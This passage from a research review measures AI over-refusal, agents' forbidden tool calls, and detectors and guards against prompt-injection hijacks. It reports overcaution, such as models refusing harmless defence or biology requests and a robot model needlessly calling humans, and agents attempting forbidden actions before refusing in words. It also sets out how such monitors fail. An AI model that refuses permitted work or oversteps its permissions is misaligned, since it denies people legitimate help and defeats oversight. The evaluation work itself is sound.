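With or without the correction, Airavata refuses far more often than Teuken, a European model, on OR-Bench but far less often on XSTest. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that XSTest is better at exposing models that react to single words, while OR-Bench has more prompts whose purpose is ambiguous. A model could pass one of these tests and still have a serious over-refusal problem.

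An average refusal rate can also hide a higher rate for prompts about a particular group. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama-3-8B, a related model, refused to respond to someone who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish, and gave discrimination as its reason.

The wording of a request can change how a model responds. Gondil sent models several paraphrases of each request and found that GPT-5.2 behaved consistently 75% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for two Claude models. A test with one wording per request therefore misses some of the variation that users would encounter.

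### Defenders who sound like attackers

Requests from people who defend computer systems are harder to judge than plainly harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process, because attackers may ask for the same information. *Defensive Refusal Bias* tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts, all from students in a sanctioned defence competition, so every refusal counts as a false alarm. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

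The models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. They were probably doing more than matching words, though. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning predicted refusals fairly well (AUROC of 0.83), while one that used only alarming words and claims of authorisation did little better than chance (0.57).

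Claims of authorisation seemed to increase refusals. When students mentioned that they were on the defending team or taking part in a competition, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% otherwise. Rewriting the prompts without the claims lowered it to 13.7%. One plausible reason is that attackers often pretend to have permission, so a model may learn to treat the claim as a warning sign. Prompts with both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation had a 50% refusal rate, but this figure deserves less weight because, judging by the other published percentages, it is based on only about ten prompts.

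Refusals were most common for requests to make systems more secure (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%), and there were none for requests to analyse logs. Some of these rates are probably too high, because refusals were counted by searching responses for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. In a check of 200 responses, this method counted 50% as refusals, while a majority vote of three people counted 35%.

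The competition also included no requests from attackers, so these data can't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worse than Llama at recognising legitimate work or just had a lower threshold for refusing.

### Both errors in biology

Marshall and colleagues measured both false alarms and misses in 52 models' responses to biology prompts. Fifteen experts wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Of the dangerous prompts, 249 cover the most hazardous subjects, such as obtaining live pathogens, and 149 cover research that has legitimate uses but could also help an attacker. Many of the harmless prompts are close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology or bioweapons. Each model received every prompt ten times.

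Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous prompts. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share. Its mistakes were mostly on subjects close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous.

By the standard formula, Sonnet 4.6 has a *d'* of about 2.5. Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the dangerous prompts and between 2% and 5% of the harmless ones, which gives a *d'* of 2.5 to 2.9. Sonnet's refusal rate on dangerous prompts was 16 points higher than Grok's, but the difference could therefore be entirely due to Sonnet's lower threshold for refusing. That threshold may still be the right one for questions about pathogens.

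An overall hit rate can hide a weak spot that attackers could exploit. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret, accounted for 42% to 45% of the misses by the four models that refused the most dangerous prompts. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. A lower threshold might not fix this weak spot if the models don't recognise the subject as dangerous at all.

### Robots with more than two choices

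A robot that sees a hazard can refuse or carry on, but it can also ask what the user means or move a knife out of the way before continuing. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that could control robots choose the right response, using 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. A video-generating model produced the scenes, because many of the hazards would be unsafe to stage.

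Depending on the task, the correct response is to proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure or call a human. Cui and colleagues measure three errors:

- *Harmful acceptance* is proceeding when the model should refuse.
- *Under-conservatism* is proceeding when the model should refuse, ask, take precautions or call a human.
- *Over-conservatism* is doing anything else when the model could safely proceed.

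Harmful acceptance is therefore the most serious part of under-conservatism. If every response other than proceeding counts as an alarm, under-conservatism is the miss rate and over-conservatism is the false-alarm rate. These are the results on single images, with the *d'* that they imply:

| Model | Harmful acceptance | Under-conservatism | Over-conservatism | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 4.6% | 49.2% | 1.7 |
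| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 1.7 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 25.2% | 66.1% | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.0% | 64.7% | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 0.0% | 7.0% | 17.4% | 2.4 |

Opus, Astra and MiMo, a small model designed for robots, have nearly the same *d'* on the simple question of whether to proceed. The comparison is rough because their thresholds are so far apart, but it gives no sign that the larger models are better at recognising when a task is safe. A benchmark containing only hazards would still put Opus and Astra far ahead of MiMo.

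They are better at deciding what to do about a hazard. Opus chose the right response, identified any risk and proposed a workable action in 56.1% of the single-image tasks, compared with 35.8% for MiMo. A false alarm may also be fairly mild here, since an unnecessary question or precaution counts the same as a refusal.

Safety training improved Qwen3.5-4B's *d'* on single images but also made the model more cautious. On image sequences, the trained model never proceeded when it should have stopped or taken precautions, but it also failed to proceed in 71.9% of the safe cases, up from 47.4%. (That rate is imprecise because the percentages imply only 57 safe cases.) It also called for human help in 55.6% of the cases it could have handled itself, up from 7.1%. A robot that behaved this way would need constant attention, even though the model's overall benchmark score improved.

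### When inaction looks like safety

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with simulated tools in areas such as medicine and finance. In the main scenarios, a user tries to make the agent do something forbidden, such as retrieving patients' records. A run counts as safe if the agent attempts no forbidden tool call, so an agent that does nothing counts as safe.

With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 80% of runs, while the other five models were safe in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs, which means it made only permitted calls in about 6% and attempted a forbidden call in about 20%. It was therefore safe in about 23% of the runs in which it used tools. Cartagena and Teixeira give a range of 11% to 24% for the six models after excluding runs without tool calls, so the 24% is probably Claude's.

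This drop from 80% to about 24% shows that Claude's lead came almost entirely from runs in which it used no tools. When it did use tools, it attempted something forbidden about as often as the other models did. An operator who expects an agent to use tools in every session shouldn't rely on the 80% figure.

The calculation doesn't rule out that Claude was better than the others at recognising forbidden requests, because it excludes runs in which a model used no tools. In these scenarios, using no tools may be the right response. If Claude recognised most of the forbidden requests and declined them immediately, excluding those runs removes its successes and leaves the requests it failed to recognise. The remaining runs may also be harder than those of a model that uses tools almost every time.

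Harmless tasks could show whether Claude was being careful or merely inactive. Cartagena and Teixeira included some, but used them to check whether their scoring rules wrongly flagged permitted work. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 harmless runs, but a model that ignored every request would get the same result. It would be more useful to know how often each model completed the permitted task.

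Inaction can make a model look safer than it is, as it did with DeepSeek V3.2. When the system prompt encouraged the model to use tools, which should have increased the risk, its safe rate rose from 21% to 50%. But for some unknown reason, the share of runs without any tool call also rose, from 7% to 35%. Among runs with tool calls, the safe rate rose only from 14% to 22%.

A model can refuse a request in words after it has already tried to carry it out. Under the same encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused the request in its final answer in 266 runs, but it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. In some cases, the model may have looked up the data and then decided not to reveal it. A test that checks only the final answer would count all 266 runs as hits.

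### Must fewer misses mean more false alarms?

Since moving the threshold trades one error for the other, a developer can reduce both only by improving a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The correlation in OR-Bench doesn't show that reducing both is impossible, because it comes from comparing different models, not from tracking one model as it improves.

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from a controlled training experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Kim and Kim began with the idea that stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" teach a model to react to alarming words. They trained several small models on the same requests but varied the example responses. Some responses contained the stock refusal followed by an explanation of the danger, and others contained only the explanation.

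Without the stock refusal, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 39%. On OKTest, a similar test, the share rose from 41% to 60%. Across both tests, false alarms fell from 60% to 35%. The model's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. If only the threshold for refusing had risen, the same drop in false alarms would have increased misses from 2% to about 8%, so the model had probably become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

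However, misses rose slightly on one of the tests. Naming the specific danger in the explanation helped further. The model then answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts and complied with 4% and 5% of the harmful requests. The experiment used small models and few safety examples, so the results may not carry over to commercial models, which are trained for much longer.

Comparisons between successive models offer weaker evidence, because developers change many things at once. In Al Hasan and Biswas's results on OR-Bench, unsafe responses to toxic prompts fell from 4.3% for Qwen-1.5-7B to 0.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Refusals of harmless prompts were 0.85% for Qwen-1.5-7B, 2.9% for Qwen-2-7B and 0.80% for Qwen-2.5-7B. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 11.1% to 3.7%, with no clear change in unsafe responses. OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Astra reduced both kinds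 of error.

When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the dangerous biology prompts, up from 45.5%, while its refusal rate for harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. The improvement seems to come from filtering in Google's API, outside the model. Marshall and colleagues present it as evidence that greater safety need not reduce usefulness.

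This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemini originally refused very few of the harmless prompts. If it refused 1% of them, a lower threshold alone would have raised the rate to about 6%, an increase large enough to notice. If it refused only 0.1%, the rate would have risen to about 0.9%, and a test with 144 harmless prompts could easily miss the difference. Using harmless prompts that are harder to distinguish from harmful ones would make this kind of comparison more informative.

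Better training cannot remove the tradeoff entirely, because people with different intentions sometimes send the same request. If 30 of 100 dangerous requests are worded exactly like 30 of 100 harmless ones, a model that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two groups. It can refuse them all and cause 30 false alarms, answer them all and cause 30 misses, or refuse some and answer the rest.

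Information from outside a request can separate legitimate requests from harmful ones. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models answer questions like the 149 less hazardous prompts for scientists whose identity and institution have been verified, because a verified identity is harder to fake than a written claim of permission. They acknowledge that scientists could share their credentials and that verifying someone's identity does not establish their intentions.

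## Experiments on detectors when attacks are rare

Operators often add a detector to an AI system because the model alone may answer a dangerous request or follow an attacker's orders. Agents are especially exposed because an attacker can hijack them by planting instructions in a web page, email or file they read. A hijacked agent has to use its tools to do what the attacker wants, so a detector can look for signs of a hijack in the record of its tool calls. Most real sessions probably contain no attack, but tests of these detectors rarely reflect that.

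Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets with both normal and anomalous sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some evaluations.

### What happens at a 2% attack rate

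To find out what such tests fail to show, Abbasi and colleagues trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions in which an agent handles email, banking, web, coding or medical tasks. The behaviour detector uses ten facts about a session, such as its number of tool calls. The combined detector adds counts of the tools the agent called, and the sequence detector also uses their order. The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data.

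About half of the test sessions were attacks. Abbasi and colleagues measured both error rates on all of them and then used the precision formula to work out what would happen if only 2% of sessions were attacks:

| Detector | AUROC | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits per 1,000 sessions | False alarms per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 16 | 278 | 5.4% |
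| Combined | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 14 | 44 | 24% |

The combined detector raises 12.2 false alarms for every hit. On the test set, about 80% of its alarms would be right, so a developer who looked only at that figure would expect the people who check the alarms to see far fewer false ones per hit.

The sequence detector has much better precision but misses more attacks, partly because its threshold was meant to catch 80% of attacks and caught only 68% in the test. At a 2% attack rate, the combined detector catches 1.8 more attacks per 1,000 sessions than the sequence detector but raises 144 more false alarms. The combined detector is the better choice only if missing an attack is worse than about 81 false alarms.

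Nobody knows the real share of hijacked sessions, and 2% is only one of the values Abbasi and colleagues tried. When 0.1% of sessions are hijacked, the combined detector's precision falls to 0.4%.

### Harmless sessions that look like attacks

Precision also depends on the kinds of harmless sessions a detector is run on. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of AgentDrift's hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 is for the benchmark's own mixture, in which 27% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives.

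Replacing all ordinary sessions with hard negatives lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6%. An operator who knows the attack rate exactly could still misestimate precision by a factor of three.

The detector also flagged 21.8% of sessions in which an attack failed because the agent did not follow the planted instructions. Abbasi and colleagues trained it to treat these sessions as harmless, which makes sense if the aim is to find hijacked agents. A security team that also wants to find attackers might find these alarms useful.

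The false-alarm rates of guards, detectors that screen requests to a chatbot, also depend on which harmless prompts are used. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested three guards on 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 hard negatives. WildGuard blocked 13 of the ordinary prompts and 78 of the hard negatives, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 1 ordinary prompt and 10 hard negatives. These samples are small, but the differences are large enough that a single false-alarm rate can't describe either guard.

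Training a detector on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble attacks, may reduce false alarms only on the kinds the developer included. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors that screen text for instructions meant to override a model's own. One had an F1 score above 0.98 but flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Adding hard negatives to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on the public prompts. For the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. They chose these prompts to expose false alarms, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

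### Thresholds that stop working

An operator's agents may use tools that did not exist when the developer set the detector's threshold. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by leaving one of the five domains out of the training data and testing on it. Since no two domains share a tool, every tool in the test was new to the detector.

The combined detector's false-alarm rate was between 12% and 32%, depending on the domain, but rose to between 50% and 72% when the domain was new. At these higher rates, if 2% of cases were attacks, at most about 4% of the detector's alarms would be correct, even if it caught every attack.

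This happened largely because the detector counts only the tools it recognizes. In a new domain, all those counts are zero, which never happened in training, and the detector raises every session's suspicion score by the same amount. In signal detection terms, the score distributions for attack and benign sessions both move to the right while the threshold stays fixed, so hits and false alarms rise together.

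The detector also became worse at telling the two kinds of session apart. In all five new domains, it ranked sessions less accurately than the behaviour detector, which ignores tool names. The sequence detector did worse still. Abbasi and colleagues then hid a growing share of the tool names within familiar domains to see when these reversals begin. The more complex detectors had lost their advantage by the time about half the names were hidden.

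Part of this problem has a fairly simple remedy. When Abbasi and colleagues hid a random fifth of the tool names during training, the sequence detector learned to handle unknown tools. Its false-alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid in the test. Without this training, the rate rose from 4.5% to 74% as they hid more names.

Thresholds can also fail when a detector has no trouble with unfamiliar tool names. Another detector in the study can handle new names because it reads the text of each step. Its false-alarm rate was 0.1% in familiar conditions but rose to between 5% and 11% in three of the new domains. In the other two, it missed more attacks instead, with hit rates of 62% in email and 35% in banking. Moving the threshold in one direction could not have corrected all five domains.

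Resetting the threshold on unlabelled local sessions, so that the detector flags the same share of sessions as before, was only a partial fix. The combined detector's false-alarm rate fell to between 22% and 31%. But when attacks made up 2% of sessions, the sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of them after the same procedure.

Retraining a detector can change its best threshold even when the data stay the same. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and chose the threshold with the best F1 each time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A threshold chosen for one version of a detector may therefore be useless for the next.

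### Clues that exist only in the benchmark

One of the simplest detectors in the AgentDrift tests, which looks only at which words and phrases a session contains, had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues found that it was relying on word patterns left by how the data had been generated. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions in the training data but in only 5% of the attacks. Removing all digits made almost no difference, because many other words gave the same kind of clue.

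AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models, has a similar flaw. Searching for five fixed phrases from its attacks gives an AUROC of 0.998, but a real attacker has no reason to use those phrases.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift worked on AgentDojo. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones, about what random alarms would produce. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo itself, they reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996, so AgentDojo does contain patterns that these detectors can learn.

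The experiment can't show what caused the failure, because the benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a hijack, and AgentDrift's sessions are synthetic. A detector trained on a large and varied set of real sessions might transfer much better.

One detector did work on both benchmarks. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, shows a language model what the user asked for and what the agent has done. The model then judges whether the newest step serves some aim that did not come from the user. The monitor needs no training on either benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two underlying models and used its own rule for raising an alarm:

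| Benchmark | Underlying model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

On AgentDojo, the two versions have almost the same AUROC (0.930 and 0.934), but Claude's alarms are correct more than three times as often as Llama's. On AgentDrift, Claude raises more false alarms than Llama. An operator who relied on one benchmark could easily choose the worse version for their own agents.

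The 32% figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 20% to 59%, because AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions and Claude flagged about 15 of them. Some of these flags arose only because Claude refused to assess a step, and the monitor treats a missing answer as an alarm. Without these refusals, the false-alarm rate would be 2.8%.

Even the monitor's success on AgentDojo may be overstated, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark. No attacker in the study adapted to any of the detectors, so the hit rates are for fixed attacks. A determined attacker would probably lower them.

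Some detectors that look for planted instructions in the text an agent reads do better. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), four of them kept false alarms near zero on two agent benchmarks while catching more than half of the attacks. The two built specifically for untrusted text reaching agents caught more than 70%, but even these missed most planted instructions unrelated to the user's task.

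### The same operation with and without permission

Researchers usually collect dangerous and harmless cases separately, which is how misleading clues get into a benchmark. If most of the dangerous actions are deletions and most of the harmless ones are searches, a detector can do well just by flagging deletions. That detector would fail on a real system where users often ask an agent to delete things.

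In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this kind of clue by keeping the operation fixed. Their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, has fifty scenarios, each with one operation and four sets of evidence about permission, two that permit the operation and two that forbid it. For instance, an agent may pay a refund while a delegation is active, but not after someone revokes it. A guardrail that uses only the operation must give the same verdict for all four sets, so its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate and its *d'* is zero.

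Three security experts labelled the 200 cases independently, and all three agreed on 186. Jing and colleagues tested eight guardrails on 160 of the cases, half permitted and half forbidden. Two guardrails made no errors. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A forbidden refund contains nothing offensive or violent, so a good content filter may be no use for checking permission.

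The matched cases also exposed a faulty guardrail that would have scored 100% on a test with only forbidden operations. Under one set of instructions, Qwen3.5-9B had to give its findings and evidence along with its decision. It stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 cases only because the software could not read its output and blocked the operation as a precaution. It also stopped 70 of the 80 permitted operations. When Jing and colleagues forced the output into a valid format, the guardrail still stopped every forbidden operation and allowed 71 of the permitted ones, up from 10.

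Separate sets of permitted and forbidden operations could also have revealed those false alarms. But in matched cases only the permission changes, so the difference between the two rates must come from how the guardrail handles permission. Matched cases can also show which kind of permission a guardrail fails to recognise, such as one person handing a task over to another.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) used matched authorised and unauthorised actions to test guards that look for signs that outside text influenced an agent's actions. Such influence can be a sign of a hijack, but it can also be innocent. One of these guards, AttriGuard, blocked 87 of 240 unauthorised actions and 113 of the 240 matching authorised ones, so there is no evidence that it could tell them apart. Two other versions of the approach missed 62.5% and 75% of the unauthorised actions when their thresholds were set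 high enough to avoid every false alarm.

Neither test estimates how often a guardrail would err in everyday use. Half of the cases in AuthorizationPairs are forbidden, and every permitted case has a forbidden twin, whereas many real operations are clearly permitted. An AI model also helped write the scenarios, and each scenario requires only one decision. Two guardrails got everything right, so the benchmark may already be too easy for comparing the best ones.

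### What a guard adds to a model that already refuses

A guard's hit rate can make it seem more useful than it is, because the model behind it would have refused many of the same requests. The guard prevents harm only when it catches a dangerous request that the model would have answered. Its false alarms matter in a similar way, since blocking a harmless request changes nothing if the model would have refused it too. Let π again be the prevalence. Per request, the guard adds:

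- extra hits = π × model's miss rate × guard's hit rate on dangerous requests the model answers
- extra false alarms = (1 − π) × model's correct-pass rate × guard's false-alarm rate on harmless requests the model answers

A good model has a low miss rate and a high correct-pass rate, so on its own it would have caught most of the attacks the guard catches and passed almost all of the harmless inputs the guard wrongly flags.

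Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the overlap. Karne sent 647 dangerous requests to Gemma-4-31B eight times each and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Each guard's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of 10,000 ordinary conversations. When the requests stated their aim plainly, the model answered 71 of them and refused 576:

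| Guard | Hit rate on requests the model refused | Hit rate on requests the model answered | Share of hits on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 83% | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 91% | 69% | 9% |
| WildGuard | 89% | 73% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 78% | 39% | 6% |

The model answered only 11% of the harmful requests, so if a guard's errors were independent of the model's, 11% of its hits would be on answered requests. The actual shares are lower because the guards and the model tend to miss the same requests. Both respond to how openly a request states its harmful aim, so less direct wording makes the model more likely to answer and the guards less likely to flag the request.

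Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and the model answers every harmless one. Out of a million requests, Llama Guard 3 would flag about 770 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 13 false alarms for each dangerous request caught. But the model would have answered only about 38 of those 770 without the detector, so the operator accepts about 260 false alarms for each dangerous answer prevented.

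This calculation may understate how useful the guard is. Attackers look for requests that work, so the model may answer a larger share of real dangerous requests than the calculation assumes. If it answered all 1,000, Llama Guard 3 would catch about 350 of them, with 29 false alarms for each one caught. Flagging a request that the model refuses can also help an operator notice a user who keeps trying.

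Zhang and colleagues studied the overlap by recording whether the guard or the model produced each refusal. They sent 100 disguised harmful requests to each of two open models protected by WildGuard, using two kinds of disguise. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 requests per 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals.

That share still overstates the protection, since some of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. Compared with the same models without a guard, harmful answers fell by only 9 to 20 per 100 requests, and the reduction of 9 could be due to chance. So between a third and two-thirds of the blocks seem to have prevented a harmful answer. When Zhang and colleagues gave the guard the original, undisguised requests, harmful answers fell by 38 to 59 per 100, but a guard in real use would never see those versions.

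A guard can catch more of the dangerous requests that a model answers if it is trained on similar ones. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on dangerous and harmless requests, each phrased more and less directly. On new dangerous requests that the model answered when they were phrased indirectly, the guard's hit rate rose from 24% to 89%. The guard also flagged 9% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 0.4%. Hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, were a poor remedy for such false alarms. When Karne added some from OR-Bench to a simpler training set, the hit rate on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%, apparently because the guard learned to treat indirect but alarming requests as safe.

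Another approach is to judge the answer the model is about to give, since an alarming request can have a harmless answer. OutGuard, described in *Safe responses matter* (2026), does this and wrongly refused fewer XSTest prompts than any of the guards its developers compared it with.

### Adding more detectors

Some operators hope that a second or third detector will catch attacks that the others miss. An extra detector helps most if its errors are independent of the others' errors, but even then it can add false alarms.

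Detectors' errors are often far from independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested detectors for agents' actions on 560 actions that should be blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Combining one of the models with a set of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the combination missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the errors were independent.

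The two language models may share a weakness, or some of the actions may simply be hard for any model to judge, and Yang's data cannot separate these explanations. The rules also depend on familiar cases, and they missed 53% on a collection of actions from areas they were not written for.

A detector's own miss rate is a poor predictor of how much protection it adds to a stack of detectors. In one of Yang's tests, extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule set's misses by 20%. But they caught nothing that got past any combination of three language models, so they would have added no protection to those stacks.

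Stacking looks even less attractive when the total number of false alarms has to stay the same. Karne combined seven detectors but allowed them a total false-alarm rate of only 1%, so each needed a stricter threshold. Together, the detectors missed 184 of 344 requests that the model answered only when they were worded less bluntly. The best single detector, at the same 1% rate, missed 153.

Jing and colleagues counted both false alarms and misses when they combined guardrails, using 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests and approved 757 of 767 permitted ones. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard's approval as well removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests. If only 1 request in 1,000 were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, the second guardrail would add about 100,000 false alarms for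 each extra forbidden request it caught. This figure is very rough because it depends on a single wrong approval. Adding the smaller Qwen3.5-9B instead clearly made the results worse on this test, since it blocked 109 more permitted requests than Qwen3.5-27B alone and caught no more forbidden ones.

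## Experiments on human reviewers who rarely meet danger

In some AI systems, a person makes the final decision. A user may have to approve each command before a coding assistant runs it, and a company's staff may read the conversations that a detector flags. Most of what these reviewers see is harmless. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, a pattern called the *low-prevalence effect*.

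### Rare targets and the threshold

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for targets in cluttered images, somewhat like those on an airport X-ray screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained a target, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got much the same result. Ten of their volunteers looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The average error rates imply these values of *d'* and *c*:

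| Images with a tool | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The volunteers were as good at telling the images apart when tools were rare, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. The *d'* values agree almost perfectly partly by luck, since each row contains only four to seven false alarms.

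*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while *d'* showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which suggests publication bias.

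Raising the threshold when targets are rare can be correct. Under the formula for the best threshold, someone with a *d'* of 3.7 should raise *c* by about 1.0 when prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, whatever weights are given to misses and false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers raised theirs by 0.8. The higher threshold becomes a problem when an employer measures reviewers' hit rate where danger is common and relies on that figure where danger is rare.

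Some of the misses happened because people noticed the tool but had already answered "no". When Fleck and Mitroff let another ten volunteers press a key to reverse their previous answer, misses at 2% prevalence fell from 27% to 10%. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses to drifting attention instead. An "undo" button would help with the first problem only if the harm is reversible, so it wouldn't help someone who had just approved the deletion of a database.

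Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they were right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Someone who approves commands all day gets similar feedback, because usually nothing bad happens.

A particular kind of danger can be rare even when danger in general is not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from the game Airport Scanner. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise.

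### Radiologists at work

Laboratory volunteers have little reason to care whether they find a target such as a hammer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested breast-cancer specialists on the job. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. With these included, about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the fourteen radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session.

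| Setting | Scans with cancer | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | +0.2 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

All 15 cancers that the clinic had missed were found by at least one of the six reviewers, and seven were found by all six. The difference in *d'* has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so it could be due to chance. The change in *c* is less likely to be due to chance.

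The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for more tests. That knowledge alone might have lowered their thresholds. Evans and colleagues consider motivation an unlikely explanation for the results, because doctors should try harder when they think the patients are real.

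### Remedies

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches in 2007, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, as lowering the threshold for reporting a target would.

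Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment that tested a similar burst on newly trained airport screeners. They examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered 50 extra targets, called probes, among 250 ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The probes seem to work by making targets feel more common, but they helped mainly with targets that resembled them. If the same is true of approval prompts, planting fake file deletions might help users notice real deletions but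 not leaked passwords.

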